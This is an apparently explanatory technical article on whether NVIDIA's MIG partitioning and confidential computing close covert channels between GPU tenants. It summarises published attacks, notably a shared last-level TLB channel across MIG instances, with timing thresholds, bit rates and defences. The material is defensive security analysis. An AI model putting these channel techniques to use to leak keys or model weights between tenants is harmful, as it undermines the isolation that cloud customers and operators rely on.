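# Whether Multi-Instance GPU partitioning and GPU confidential computing close covert channels within a GPU

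## How can two programs on one GPU signal to each other?

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that runs thousands of threads at once. GPUs are expensive, and a single job often leaves much of one idle, so some cloud operators rent the same GPU to several customers, or tenants, at a time. The operator intends to prevent tenants from reading each other's data or passing each other messages. A covert channel is a hidden path that lets two cooperating programs, a sender and a receiver, communicate anyway. On a GPU, they usually do this through hardware that both of them need. To send a one, the sender keeps that hardware busy, which slows the receiver's work. To send a zero, it leaves the hardware alone. The receiver reads the bits by timing its own work.

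NVIDIA offers two features that might prevent programs on one GPU from signaling to each other. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides one chip between tenants, and GPU confidential computing encrypts a tenant's transfers and lets the tenant verify the GPU before trusting it. How much either feature can help depends on what the programs share.

### The path of a memory access

A program on the CPU launches a kernel, a function that the GPU runs in many threads. The threads run on streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the basic compute units of an NVIDIA GPU. The H100, a data-centre GPU from 2022, has up to 132 SMs, and a full B200 has 148, according to NVIDIA. An SM handles threads in groups of 32 called warps.

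When a warp loads data from memory, its load instruction first enters the SM's load/store unit, which almost every memory instruction on that SM must pass through. Han and Talbot (2026) worked out the next steps by experiment in *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks*. The unit compares the requested addresses with the labels, or tags, of the L1 cache, a small, fast memory inside the SM. If the data are present, the unit reads them and the access ends without leaving the SM.

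Otherwise the request crosses a switching network, the crossbar, to one slice of the L2 cache, a larger on-chip memory that serves every SM. If the L2 does not hold the data either, a memory controller fetches them from the GPU's own DRAM. *Behind Bars*, by Gu, Levine and colleagues, reports that the L1 is fastest, the L2 is slower, and DRAM is slowest. A program that times its own loads can therefore tell roughly how far each one travelled.

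Programs use virtual addresses, which the GPU's memory management unit must convert into physical addresses by walking through several levels of page tables. That walk is slow, so the GPU keeps recent translations in small caches called translation lookaside buffers (TLBs). NVIDIA does not document the TLBs, but Zhang, Allen and colleagues reverse-engineered them on the A30 and A100 data-centre GPUs in *TunneLs for Bootlegging* (2023) and found three levels. A pair of neighbouring SMs shares the first level, a larger cluster of SMs shares the second, and all the SMs on the chip share the third.

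Two programs on different SMs of an undivided GPU share the crossbar, the L2 cache, the memory controllers, the DRAM and the last-level TLB. Two programs on the same SM also share its L1 cache, load/store unit and arithmetic units. In *Constructing and Characterizing Covert Channels on GPGPUs* (2017), Naghibijouybari, Khasawneh and Abu-Ghazaleh built working channels on three NVIDIA GPUs. Their L1 channel needed both kernels on the same SM, while their L2 and main-memory channels worked from any SM. The channel through the arithmetic units had the strictest placement requirement, because warps slowed each other only if the same scheduler within the SM served them both.

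### How operators share a GPU

NVIDIA's *Architecture*, a page of its documentation on GPU sharing, explains that programs take turns by default. Work from different CUDA contexts (roughly, different GPU processes) cannot execute on the compute engine at the same time, and a scheduler gives each context a slice of time. Kubernetes operators can use this time-slicing to share one GPU among many containers, but NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* warns that it provides no memory or fault isolation between them.

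Multi-Process Service (MPS) is NVIDIA software that lets kernels from several processes run at once, without dividing the caches or memory bandwidth between them. NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS* describes the processes' address spaces as fully isolated, so older papers, including Zhang and colleagues', are out of date when they criticize MPS for lacking separate address spaces. But according to the same page, kernels from different processes can run on the same SM, and limiting one process's share does not reserve anything for the others.

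NVIDIA's vGPU software shares a GPU between virtual machines. According to NVIDIA's *Overview*, each machine gets a fixed portion of the GPU's memory, and in the ordinary mode the machines take turns on the compute units. MIG gives each tenant a hardware partition with its own SMs and its own share of the memory system, so tenants run at the same time. An operator can also combine vGPU with MIG.

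### What carries the signal

Two programs can signal most directly through contention, the slowdown that one causes the other when both need the same hardware at the same moment. Han and Talbot measured it inside a single SM. The L1 cache stores its data in 32 banks, and when the threads of one load request different words from the same bank, the bank serves them one at a time. On the A100 and H100, each additional word adds exactly two cycles. While one program keeps the banks or the tag-lookup units busy, another program's loads take longer to finish.

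Han and Talbot used that delay to build a channel between two MPS processes, with a sender and a receiver on every SM. It carried 44.0 Mbit/s on an H100 with fewer than 1% of the bits wrong. It reached 27.0 Mbit/s on an A100 and 20.0 Mbit/s on the older V100. The channel is faster on the newer chips partly because they have more SMs and partly because each SM can carry shorter bits. However, an MPS server normally accepts processes from only one user. An operator can switch on a multi-user mode, but NVIDIA states that this removes the isolation between users, and Zhang and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that a cloud would put strangers together under MPS. The 44.0 Mbit/s figure is therefore better read as a measure of how fast data can leak when processes fully share the SMs than as a measure of the risk to cloud customers.

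A signal can also outlast the program that made it. In the classic case, the receiver fills part of a cache with its own data, the sender either pushes that data out or does nothing, and the receiver then reads the data again and times the read. The two need not run at the same time, so long as nothing resets the cache between their turns. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) demonstrated this with another kind of leftover state. NVIDIA's Grace Hopper chip keeps hardware counters of how often the GPU touches regions of CPU memory. In the paper's test, one process brought a counter close to its threshold and stopped. A second process then touched many of its own pages, and when the first process resumed, the hardware had usually reassigned its counter.

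A program can also leak information more directly, through data it leaves in memory. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024) notes that GPUs historically lacked the protections that CPUs have against this. Wiping GPU memory between tenants removes the data, but not necessarily the traces in caches, TLBs and counters.

The receiver does not always need a clock, because some software reports figures that another program can change. *Side Channel Attacks on GPUs* (Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues, 2019) used two sources that were open to ordinary users at the time, the amount of free GPU memory and the performance counters that record such things as cache hits. A program could read the counters only for its own kernels, but another program could still change them by displacing the first program's cached data. NVIDIA published a security advisory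 in response, and by default only administrators can now read the counters. Free memory is less of a problem under vGPU, where each virtual machine has a fixed portion that another machine's allocations should not change.

Permissions can hide a counter, but a delay is much harder to hide because ordinary programs can read the GPU's clock register and time their own instructions. Taking turns doesn't remove every source of delay either. Under the vGPU scheduler that NVIDIA's *vGPU Features* calls "best effort", a virtual machine may use time that its neighbours leave idle. Its speed then depends on their load, so a neighbour can signal to it by deliberately varying that load.

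### Covert channels, side channels and the threat model

In a side channel, an attacker learns about a victim that is not cooperating. The shared hardware is often the same as in a covert channel, and Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) used one path for both in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*. Their two programs ran on separate GPUs that shared the server's main memory. When a cooperating sender switched its transfers on and off, the receiver collected 20 bit/s almost without error. Without a cooperating sender, the receiver could still estimate the length of a language model's answers from how long the disturbance lasted. But the full attack succeeded on only about two thirds of fresh victim processes, and it needed a victim that sent a steady stream of data to main memory.

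Covert channels are easier to build than side channels because a sender picks the strongest signal it can make and repeats it when a bit is lost, while a victim just runs its own work. Naghibijouybari and colleagues found side channels difficult in 2019 because a GPU runs so many threads, with such small caches, that an attacker struggles to connect a particular cache miss with anything the victim did. Covert channels are also harder to get rid of, since noise that would hide a victim's activity may only slow a sender down.

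The usual threat model for a covert channel has two programs run by different tenants, neither with special privileges. Each can launch kernels, allocate its own memory and read the clock, but cannot open the other's memory, run the administrator's profiling tools or alter the driver. The sender already holds the secret and only has to transmit it to the receiver. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the sender could be a trojan inside a machine-learning framework. A company installs the framework and trains a private model with it, and the trojan then signals to a receiver that the attacker runs on a rented share of the same GPU.

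Covert channels matter where the tenant or the operator has already blocked the ordinary ways of sending data out, since a trojan with network access could upload the secret directly. The attacker also has to get the receiver onto the same GPU as the trojan. This is feasible on at least some services. Zhang and colleagues registered several accounts with Puzl Cloud, a commercial platform, and got three tenants onto a single A100. The operator in this scenario is honest and wants the isolation to hold, whereas confidential computing is meant for tenants who do not trust the operator.

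### What a transmission rate means

A fast channel full of errors may carry less than a slow clean one, so researchers often compare channels by capacity, the rate of reliable information after errors are allowed for. Gu and colleagues compute it as

C = R × (1 − H(e)), where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

R is the raw bit rate, e is the fraction of bits received incorrectly, and H is the binary entropy function. With no errors, H is 0 and the capacity equals R. At an error rate of 11%, H is about one half, so the capacity is about half of R. At 50%, H is 1 and the capacity is zero, because the received bits are no better than random guesses.

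The fastest setting that Zhang and colleagues tested in their laboratory reached 31.47 kbit/s with an average error of 0.21%. H(0.0021) is about 0.022, which leaves 97.8% of the raw rate, or 30.8 kbit/s. This figure is approximate because the formula assumes that errors only flip bits, while the experiment's error measure also counted bits that the receiver missed or added.

Whether 30 kbit/s is a lot depends on what the attacker wants. At 10 kbit/s, a 256-bit encryption key takes about 26 milliseconds to send. A language model with eight billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, is 16 GB, or 128 billion bits, and would take about 148 days. The table gives times for the measured channels, calculated the same way. For Han and Talbot's channel, the calculation uses the worst error rate they allowed, 1%, which reduces 44 Mbit/s to about 40.

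| Channel | Capacity | 256-bit key | 16 GB model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, between two GPUs | 20 bit/s | 13 seconds | about 200 years |
| Round figure for comparison | 10 kbit/s | 26 milliseconds | 148 days |
| Zhang and colleagues, between MIG instances | 30.8 kbit/s | 8 milliseconds | 48 days |
| Han and Talbot, on shared SMs under MPS | about 40 Mbit/s | 6 microseconds | 53 minutes |

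Every channel in the table is fast enough to leak a key, but only the one on shared SMs could plausibly leak a whole model before someone replaced the model or moved the job. Slowing a channel down can therefore protect model weights, but it does very little to protect passwords and keys. A stolen key may be all the attacker needs if they can get an encrypted copy of the model elsewhere.

### What "closed" can mean

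Engineers may call a covert channel closed because the tenants no longer share the resource it used. Two tenants on different SMs, for example, cannot compete for one load/store unit. Han and Talbot apply this reasoning to an attack related to their channel, in which a single warp slowed a neighbour's matrix multiplication more than 500-fold on an H100. They write that MIG stops the attack by giving each tenant its own SMs. This is the strongest kind of closure, but it applies only to the resource that is separated, so separate SMs do not close a channel through a shared TLB.

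A weaker claim is that the channel still exists but its capacity stays below a stated limit. The limit has to suit the secret, since even 1 bit/s delivers a 256-bit key in a little over four minutes. A measured rate can't prove that a limit holds, because it reflects only what one team achieved with one design. *A Survey of Techniques for Improving Security of GPUs* (2018) lists about 40 kbit/s for the basic L1 channel from the 2017 work, but in that same work Naghibijouybari and colleagues reached 4 Mbit/s without errors by synchronising the two sides and using many parts of the GPU in parallel. Anyone who promises a limit therefore needs an argument about the best possible sender.

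The weakest claim is that nobody has published an attack yet. Han and Talbot object to treating this as security, and call whatever a hardware unit does beyond the known channels "untested, not safe". MIG's history supports their objection. NVIDIA introduced MIG in 2020, promising separate paths through the entire memory system. Nobody published an attack of this kind until 2023, when Zhang and colleagues reported that all instances on an A30 or A100 still shared its last-level TLB.

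## Which parts of the GPU does MIG separate?

MIG divides most of the GPU among instances but leaves the TLB shared. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the MIG user guide, each instance has its own crossbar ports, L2 slices, memory controllers and DRAM address buses. MIG also divides the SMs and the engines that copy data and decode video.

NVIDIA presents this separation mainly as a guarantee of steady performance. An instance should keep its cache space and memory bandwidth however heavily other instances use theirs. That would remove most of the contention that covert channels use, but steady performance is a looser requirement than secrecy. A receiver that repeats its measurement many times might detect a 1% delay that a customer would not notice.

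### How MIG builds an instance

MIG divides a GPU's memory and SMs into fixed-size slices. NVIDIA's *Concepts* defines a memory slice as roughly one eighth of the GPU's memory, together with the memory controllers and L2 cache that serve it. An SM slice is roughly one seventh of the SMs. A GPU instance combines one or more slices of each type with some of the GPU's other engines.

MIG separates SMs by graphics processing cluster (GPC), a group of several SM pairs. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026), which used an A100, describes the GPC as the smallest piece of compute hardware that MIG can give to an instance. Zhang and colleagues likewise write that each GPC belongs to a single instance. Tenants in different instances therefore share no SMs and no hardware that serves only one SM pair or one GPC, such as the first two levels of TLB.

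The operator has to pick from a list of profiles. In a name such as 1g.5gb, the first number is the number of SM slices and the second is the memory in gigabytes. An A100 with 40 GB can hold seven 1g.5gb instances, or one 4g.20gb and one 3g.20gb. The table shows the smallest standard profile on five GPUs, according to NVIDIA's *Supported MIG Profiles*.

| GPU | Profile | Share of SMs | Share of memory and L2 | Copy engines | Video decoders | Most instances |
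|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A30 | 1g.6gb | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 of 4 | none | 4 |
| A100 (40 GB) | 1g.5gb | 1/7 | 1/8 | 1 of 7 | none | 7 |
| H100 (80 GB) | 1g.10gb | 1/7 | 1/8 | 1 of 8 | 1 | 7 |
| B200 | 1g.23gb | 1/7 | 1/8 | 2 of 16 | 1 | 7 |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | 1g.24gb | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 of 4 | 1 | 4 |

Copy engines move data between the GPU's memory and the rest of the server. Every instance has at least one of its own, so tenants do not queue for the same engine, but their transfers still share the link to the host.

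On both the A100 and the H100, each media engine belongs to at most one instance. An A100 has five video decoders, one JPEG decoder and one optical-flow unit, which estimates motion between video frames. An ordinary 1g.5gb instance gets none of these. A variant of that profile includes one of each, but only one instance at a time can use it. An H100 has seven video decoders and seven JPEG decoders, enough for every instance to have one of each, but only one optical-flow unit.

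NVIDIA's tables leave some doubt about whether B200 instances share a video decoder. They list one decoder for each of seven small instances, but also only one for an instance that covers the entire GPU. NVIDIA's product page describes the decoders as dedicated to each instance, so the table is probably wrong. If instances did share a decoder, two tenants could signal through it. The H100's 1g.20gb profile is also odd because it has a quarter of the memory but only an eighth of the L2 cache, even though NVIDIA defines a memory slice as including its share of the cache.

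Tenants cannot normally change these boundaries. According to NVIDIA's *Deployment Considerations*, turning MIG on requires administrator rights, and so does creating or destroying an instance unless the operator delegates that power.

### GPU instances and compute instances

An operator can divide a GPU instance further into compute instances. Each has its own SM slices, but NVIDIA states that compute instances in the same GPU instance share that GPU instance's memory and engines. For example, a 4g.20gb instance on an A100 can hold four compute instances with one SM slice each. All four share its 20 GB of memory, its half of the L2 cache and its copy engines.

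Two programs in neighbouring compute instances cannot compete for an L1 cache or an arithmetic unit, because those are inside the SMs, which they do not share. They can still push each other's data out of the L2 cache and slow each other's access to DRAM. They can also exchange data officially through CUDA's inter-process communication, which lets one process open GPU memory that another has allocated. This works between compute instances but not between GPU instances.

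Compute instances therefore suit several jobs from one tenant, while tenants who distrust each other need separate GPU instances. When researchers report an attack across MIG instances, they mean across GPU instances. With driver release R570, NVIDIA supports peer-to-peer transfers between MIG instances on the same GPU. These transfers are an ordinary way of moving data, so even with separate GPU instances, the operator has to make sure that separate tenants cannot set them up.

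### Why the older channels fail between GPU instances

The fastest channels use hardware inside a single SM. The L1 channel from 2017 used the constant cache, which stores read-only values. *A Survey of Techniques for Improving Security of GPUs* explains that this cache was easy to fill because it was small. A sender in another GPU instance cannot use the receiver's constant cache, since none of the sender's threads ever run on the receiver's SMs. The same is true of the load/store unit. Han and Talbot found that its four tag-lookup units together serve only one instruction at a time for the whole SM, which makes them a good bottleneck for a sender on the same SM. The arithmetic-unit channel also fails between instances, because it depends on the warp scheduler, which is part of an SM.

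Running programs on separate SMs does not stop an L2 covert channel, which works from any SM on an undivided GPU. A cache is divided into many sets, and each address can go into only one of them. In *Spy in the GPU-box* (2022), the attackers monitored a single L2 set to detect when another program evicted their data, whereas earlier attacks on discrete graphics cards had measured only total contention. This method requires both programs to use the same set, and MIG prevents that by giving each instance different L2 slices. The survey suggested cache partitioning as a defence in 2018, two years before NVIDIA introduced MIG.

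The L2 channel from 2017 used a second-level constant cache that served every SM. NVIDIA does not include constant caches in its list of the parts MIG separates. If a newer GPU keeps constants in the ordinary L2 slices, MIG divides them too. That is an inference, however, and the last-level TLB was not on the list either.

The 2017 main-memory channel used atomic operations, which read and change a value in one indivisible step. A GPU has a limited number of units for these operations, so a burst of atomics from one program delays another's. NVIDIA GPUs carry out atomics on global memory at the L2 cache, so dividing the L2 slices should also divide these units.

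Requests can also collide in the crossbar on their way to the L2. *Spy in the GPU-box* credits Ahn and colleagues with a covert channel through this interconnect. Under MIG, each instance's requests use its own crossbar ports and go to its own L2 slices. A crossbar can connect many pairs of ports at once, so traffic between one pair need not delay traffic between another. It is hard to tell from outside whether NVIDIA's design prevents all such delays.

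A sender can slow a receiver's DRAM accesses in two ways. It can fill a memory controller's request queue, or it can repeatedly force a DRAM bank to switch rows. Each bank can have only one row of data open at a time, so a request for a different row must wait for the switch. MIG gives each memory channel, including its controller and banks, to a single instance, so two tenants should never share a queue or bank.

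Gu and colleagues extend this reasoning to earlier attacks through caches, arithmetic units, memory components, performance counters and scheduling. They write that all of these relied on sharing that MIG removes, and so no longer work between instances. They did not rerun the attacks one by one. The argument is convincing for anything inside an SM, where the two tenants share no hardware. For the crossbar and DRAM, it depends on NVIDIA's description of the chip being accurate.

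### What outsiders have measured

Zhang and colleagues (2023) did not examine the L2, the crossbar, the memory controllers or the DRAM buses, because they thought NVIDIA had already demonstrated solid partitioning there. Gu and colleagues later tested the L2 directly on an H100 to see whether a program in one instance could evict another's data.

Their detector program filled every set in its own instance's part of the L2, waited, and then counted how many of its cache lines were missing. It found missing lines without using a clock, so timing noise could not hide an eviction. Meanwhile, a second program ran in another instance. In some trials it issued loads, stores and atomics that reached the L2, including some that missed there and went on to DRAM. In others it used the GPU driver, for example to launch kernels, manage memory, or create and destroy CUDA contexts. The researchers ran the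 detector 1,000 times against each activity.

In a test that covered every L2 set, loads, stores and atomics in one instance never evicted a line belonging to the other. This is strong evidence that the older L2 channels don't work between instances on that GPU, because they depend on such evictions.

One driver operation did cross the boundary. Whenever a program destroyed a CUDA context, which normally happens when a GPU process ends, the GPU flushed the L2 cache of every instance, and the detector lost all its lines. Gu and colleagues consider this difficult to exploit, since applications usually create and destroy contexts only when they start and finish. That is a reasonable argument for a side channel, where the attacker has to wait for the victim, but the sender in a covert channel can end processes on purpose. Signalling this way would be slow, since starting and stopping a GPU process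 takes far longer than loading data, and other tenants' processes would add errors. Even a very slow channel can leak a key, however, and Gu and colleagues did not report a rate.

The eviction test reveals little about the crossbar or DRAM, because it checked for missing cache lines, not slower loads. The researchers also used NVIDIA's profiler to count the L2 requests of a kernel in one instance, and heavy loads, stores and atomics in another instance did not change the count. But the profiled kernel did almost nothing except increment a counter, so a busy crossbar or memory controller could hardly have slowed it. A more informative test would time memory accesses in one instance while a neighbour saturates its own DRAM channels. Without such a test, we have only NVIDIA's statement that MIG separates the crossbar, memory controllers and DRAM.

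Gu and colleagues also showed that memory barriers in one instance slow some loads in another without evicting anything from the L2.

### MIG compared with MPS

NVIDIA describes MPS partitions as logical and MIG partitions as physical. Processes under MPS share the scheduling hardware even when MPS caps the percentage of SMs each process uses. An error in one MPS process can also affect the others, whereas MIG contains it. The table compares what two programs share under each arrangement.

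| Hardware | Two MPS processes | Two compute instances in one GPU instance | Two GPU instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMs, with their L1 caches and arithmetic units | often shared | separate | separate |
| L2 slices | shared | shared | separate |
| Memory controllers and DRAM channels | shared | shared | separate |
| Copy and media engines | shared | shared | separate |
| Last-level TLB on the A30 and A100 | shared | shared | shared |

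As one would expect, the channel that Han and Talbot built under MPS was measured to be faster than the one that Zhang and colleagues built between MIG instances, by a factor of about 1,400. This ratio is rough because the two teams used different GPUs and designs.

MPS is more flexible than MIG. It supports up to 48 processes on a GPU, while MIG supports seven instances. MPS limits can change each time a process starts, but an operator can resize MIG instances only when they are idle. Operators can also run MPS inside a MIG instance, which lets a tenant run several of its own jobs in one partition without weakening the boundary with its neighbours. But if an operator put different tenants in the same partition under MPS, they would again have every channel that MIG had removed.

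### Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell

MIG first appeared in the Ampere generation, on the A100 and later the A30. The second version, introduced with Hopper in 2022, still divides the SMs and the memory system. Gu and colleagues explain that it also adds hardware that lets a confidential virtual machine use a single instance instead of an entire GPU.

Blackwell extended MIG to more kinds of products. NVIDIA's *Supported GPUs* lists up to seven instances on the B200 and GB200, four on the RTX PRO 6000, and two on the smaller RTX PRO 5000 and 4500. On the RTX PRO 6000, some instances can run graphics as well as computation, so MIG has more hardware to keep separate. NVIDIA also advertises MIG for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell.

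Each of the large Blackwell GPUs consists of two dies. NVIDIA says that data crosses between them over an "L2 fabric", which adds delay. NVIDIA does not list this fabric among the four parts it names as separate for each instance. Two tenants that both send traffic across it might be able to slow each other down, but whether this ever happens depends on how MIG places instances on the dies.

Three outside teams have tested the two older generations, but none of them tested Blackwell. Zhang and colleagues tested the A30 and A100. Gu and colleagues tested the A30, A100, H100 and H200, with drivers released between August 2024 and July 2025. Nazaraliyev and colleagues tested the Hopper GPU in the Grace Hopper chip and found that its instances share the counters that control page migration.

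NVIDIA told Gu and colleagues that Blackwell has stronger isolation between instances, which weakens the signal in their attack relative to the noise, but gave no details. A cooperating sender can still compensate for a weaker signal by holding each bit for longer. Newer generations are also not always better isolated. Launching a kernel disturbs the L2 timing of other instances on Hopper but not on the older Ampere. Results from Hopper therefore cannot establish how Blackwell behaves. Gu and colleagues had no access to AMD GPUs, so they could not test the MI300X's comparable partition mode, Core Partitioned X-celerator (CPX).

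## Does MIG separate address translation?

MIG separates only part of the hardware that translates addresses. Zhang and colleagues used the last-level TLB, which all instances on an A30 or A100 share, to send data from one instance to another. This was the first published attack on MIG's hardware isolation.

### A TLB channel on undivided GPUs

Covert channels through a GPU's TLB predate the attack on MIG. Nayak, B. and colleagues (2021), in *(Mis)managed*, built one on an undivided NVIDIA 1080 Ti. Earlier studies of that GPU generation had missed its last-level TLB. With ordinary 2 MB pages, a program would have had to touch more than 32 GB of memory to fill it, and the card had only 11 GB. Nayak and colleagues used unified virtual memory, a CUDA feature that gives the CPU and GPU a common address space and used 64 KB pages on this card. With the smaller pages, touching a little over 1 GB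 was enough to reveal this third-level TLB, which every SM shared.

Their channel carried 81 kbit/s between two processes that ran at the same time under MPS. Without MPS, the processes took turns, and the rate was about 40 times lower. The researchers also modified a GPU-accelerated database to leak rows through the channel while inserting new ones.

The 1080 Ti does not support MIG, so Nayak and colleagues could not test the channel between instances. They pointed out that an operator can run several processes inside one instance, where the channel would still work.

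### Which SMs share each level

Zhang and colleagues found the following structure on both the A30 and the A100. They calculated that the second level covers 64 GB, and the other coverage figures come from the same method.

| TLB level | Shared by | Entries | Coverage with 2 MB pages | Coverage with 64 KB pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (data) | two neighbouring SMs | 16 | 32 MB | 1 MB |
| Second | all SMs in one GPC | 2,048 | 64 GB | 2 GB |
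| Last | all SMs on the GPU | 4,096 | 128 GB | 4 GB |

The lower two levels cover so much memory because each of their entries can hold translations for 16 neighbouring pages. A separate first-level TLB for instructions has another 16 entries.

MIG separates the first two levels automatically when it divides the GPCs, but NVIDIA would have had to divide the last level on purpose.

### How the researchers found the shared level

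This structure was hard to work out from timing alone. On GPUs that support MIG, an access takes about as long whether its translation is in the first level or the second, and the last level is hard to tell apart from those two. Zhang and colleagues instead looked for stale translations, a method they adapted from earlier work on CPUs. When software changes a page table in memory, the GPU's TLBs keep the old translation until the driver clears it.

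The researchers had a program read from a page, which loaded that page's translation into the TLBs. The program then accessed other pages that might displace the translation. The researchers then changed the page table so that the same virtual address pointed to a different physical page, and the program read the address again. It got the old contents if the translation was still in a TLB, and the new contents if the translation had been evicted.

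The experiment ran one thread on each of two SMs to test whether they shared a TLB level. One thread touched a very large number of pages, while the other touched few enough for their translations to fit in the level under test. If the second thread still lost translations, the two SMs shared that level.

They did this first with MIG switched off, then repeated it inside a MIG instance, where every level looked the same as before. They had expected this of the first two levels, but the last level should have looked smaller from inside one instance if MIG had divided it. Further tests confirmed that a program in one instance could displace the translations of a program in another.

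Editing page tables requires control of the machine, which a cloud tenant does not have, but using the channel does not require editing them. Now that the structure is public, two ordinary programs can signal each other by reading their own memory and timing the reads.

### How the signal works

The receiver repeatedly reads a few of its own pages, chosen so that their translations do not fit in the first two levels but stay in the last one. Each read takes less than 850 cycles. To signal, the sender reads pages of its own that push the receiver's translations out of the last level. The GPU then walks the page tables to translate the receiver's addresses, and almost all of the receiver's reads take more than 1,250 cycles. The two ranges barely overlap, so the receiver needs very few measurements to recognise a bit.

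The last-level TLB has two halves. The sender disturbs one half to send a zero and the other to send a one, so the receiver can tell a zero from no transmission.

Each half also has a small buffer for translations that the main table has recently displaced, and all instances share these buffers too. A buffer can hold translations from only one part of the table at a time, so it empties when a translation arrives from another part. The sender can therefore disturb the receiver even if the two programs use different parts of the table. A hardware fix that divided the table between instances but left the buffers shared would probably not close the channel.

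### Results in the laboratory and in a commercial cloud

In the laboratory, Zhang and colleagues split an A30 into two instances, each with 28 SMs and 12 GB of memory. They sent 8 KB of random data ten times at each of several speeds.

Most errors at the higher speeds occurred in long runs of the same bit, where the receiver miscounted the bits. In other cases, the change from a zero to a one was so blurred that the receiver missed a bit. Short pauses between bits fixed both problems, and the channel then ran without errors at up to 18.04 kbit/s. The channel can carry more than that, however, because errors reduce its capacity at the fastest setting, 31.47 kbit/s, by only about 2%.

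The researchers then moved to Puzl Cloud, where their three accounts shared one A100. The receiver's tenant and the sender's tenant each had a quarter of the GPU, and a third tenant had half. The channel's settings from the A30 worked unchanged on the A100. The table shows the average results when the tenants were idle and when one of them trained ResNet-50, an image-recognition network.

| Conditions | Rate without pauses | Error | Rate with pauses | Error |
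|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory A30 | 31.47 kbit/s | 0.21% | 17.52 kbit/s | 0% |
| Cloud A100, other work idle | 31.36 kbit/s | 0.23% | 17.48 kbit/s | 0% |
| Cloud A100, third tenant training | 31.30 kbit/s | 0.22% | 17.35 kbit/s | 0% |
| Cloud A100, sender's tenant training | 25.42 kbit/s | 0.47% | 14.39 kbit/s | 0.28% |

The third tenant's training made almost no difference. Training in the sender's own instance slowed the channel, mainly because the two jobs had to take turns on that instance's SMs. In one recording, the sender paused for nearly 1,000 of the receiver's measurements and then resumed. The signal was clear apart from these interruptions, but the receiver could lose a bit or count it twice if the GPU switched jobs in the middle of it.

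The last row most closely matches the trojan attack that an operator should worry about. Even there, the channel carries about 24 kbit/s, enough to send a 256-bit key in roughly 11 milliseconds.

Higher rates may be possible. Zhang and colleagues sent one bit at a time, while Nayak and colleagues reached their higher rate by sending up to 14 bits in parallel from different SMs. Zhang and colleagues did not report trying this, and the shared buffers might make it harder on an A100.

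### Why ordinary workloads add so little noise

Ordinary programs rarely use the last-level TLB on these GPUs, so a covert channel through it should have less noise than one through a typical shared cache, which other programs usually use constantly. The second-level TLB in each GPC covers up to 64 GB, and an instance that shares an A30 or A100 with another has at most 40 GB of memory. Once a program has warmed up, the second level can therefore hold every translation it needs.

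This argument matters more than the ResNet-50 experiment, which used only 4 GB of GPU memory. A language model that filled a 40 GB instance should produce just as little noise if it used 2 MB pages, which CUDA normally allocates. Unified memory starts with 64 KB pages and merges them into a 2 MB page once a program has used enough of them, so a program that accesses scattered addresses may keep the small pages. With 64 KB pages, the second level covers only 2 GB.

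Zhang and colleagues used such a program to show that one tenant could also slow another down. The program repeatedly read 3,700 objects scattered across unified memory, too many for the second-level TLB but few enough for the last-level TLB. It normally took 6.34 seconds, but it took 28% longer, 8.11 seconds, when a program in another instance kept sweeping the last-level TLB. In its white paper on the A100, NVIDIA promises that one client cannot affect another's work. That promise does not hold for programs that use memory this way, though few do.

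The calculation may also give a different result on newer GPUs with more memory. An instance with half of a B200's memory has about 90 GB, which is more than a second-level TLB of the A100's size could cover. NVIDIA may have enlarged the TLBs, but it does not publish their sizes.

### What a victim's startup reveals

The shared TLB can also leak information about a tenant who is not cooperating. Loading a machine-learning framework and its data requires many new translations, which reach the last-level TLB. Zhang and colleagues recorded this activity from a neighbouring instance on an A30 during the first 30 seconds of training.

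A classifier trained on 100 recordings for each of six frameworks, including PyTorch and TensorFlow, identified the framework correctly every time in cross-validation. It also made no mistakes when the victim trained a different network or used a different dataset. An attacker might use the result to guess which ready-made container image the victim is running, and then look for known weaknesses in it.

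This side channel is much narrower than the covert channel. The attacker has to be watching when the job starts, and had only six frameworks to choose from. The experiment tested only whether the attacker could identify the framework, although Gu and colleagues later described the result as identifying the victim's neural network.

### A defence in software

The obvious fix is to divide the last-level TLB in hardware. That would not help the A30s and A100s already in data centres, so Zhang and colleagues also built a defence that operators could run on them.

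The operator keeps one MIG instance free of tenants and runs a monitoring program in it. The monitor checks the TLB buffers much as the receiver does. Since ordinary programs seldom use the last-level TLB, a burst of displaced translations suggests that someone is signalling. Once misses in a short period pass a threshold, the monitor fills the buffers with its own translations for a while, so the receiver's reads are slow whatever the sender does.

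A prototype monitor disrupted the channel without measurably delaying the third tenant, whose training run took about 79 minutes with or without the monitor. The main cost is that the operator can no longer rent out the instance the monitor uses, which on an A30 is at least a quarter of the GPU. Constant monitoring also uses more power.

It is unclear whether the monitor reacts soon enough, because the paper does not report how long detection takes. At the channel's full speed, sending a 256-bit key takes only about 8 milliseconds. A sender might also stay below the detection threshold by transmitting slowly. Lowering the threshold would catch slower senders but also produce more false alarms from programs that use scattered memory. The paper gives no figures for false alarms.

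An operator could flood the buffers all the time instead of relying on detection. Most tenants would probably not notice, but programs that need the last-level TLB would run more slowly and the power bill would rise further. Zhang and colleagues did not test this variant. Nayak and colleagues had suggested making the GPU's clock less precise, which would hamper many timing channels, but they acknowledged that this would harm legitimate programs that need accurate timing.

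### Has NVIDIA fixed the TLB on Hopper?

Zhang and colleagues reported the flaw to NVIDIA in October 2022. NVIDIA replied that it had opened a ticket for its developers, but the researchers had heard nothing more when they wrote their paper. As far as anyone outside NVIDIA has shown, the Ampere hardware still has the flaw.

Gu and colleagues write that NVIDIA says it has mitigated the TLB side channel on Hopper. They cite a white paper on the H100's confidential mode, Nertney's *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (2023). Its section on side channels explains how the H100 locks down remote management, the debugging port and the performance counters, but not how it protects the TLB. NVIDIA may have given each instance its own part of the TLB's last level, or it may only have made the signal harder to read. If the change is in the hardware, NVIDIA probably designed it before it heard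 from Zhang and colleagues, since it heard from them in the same year it released the H100.

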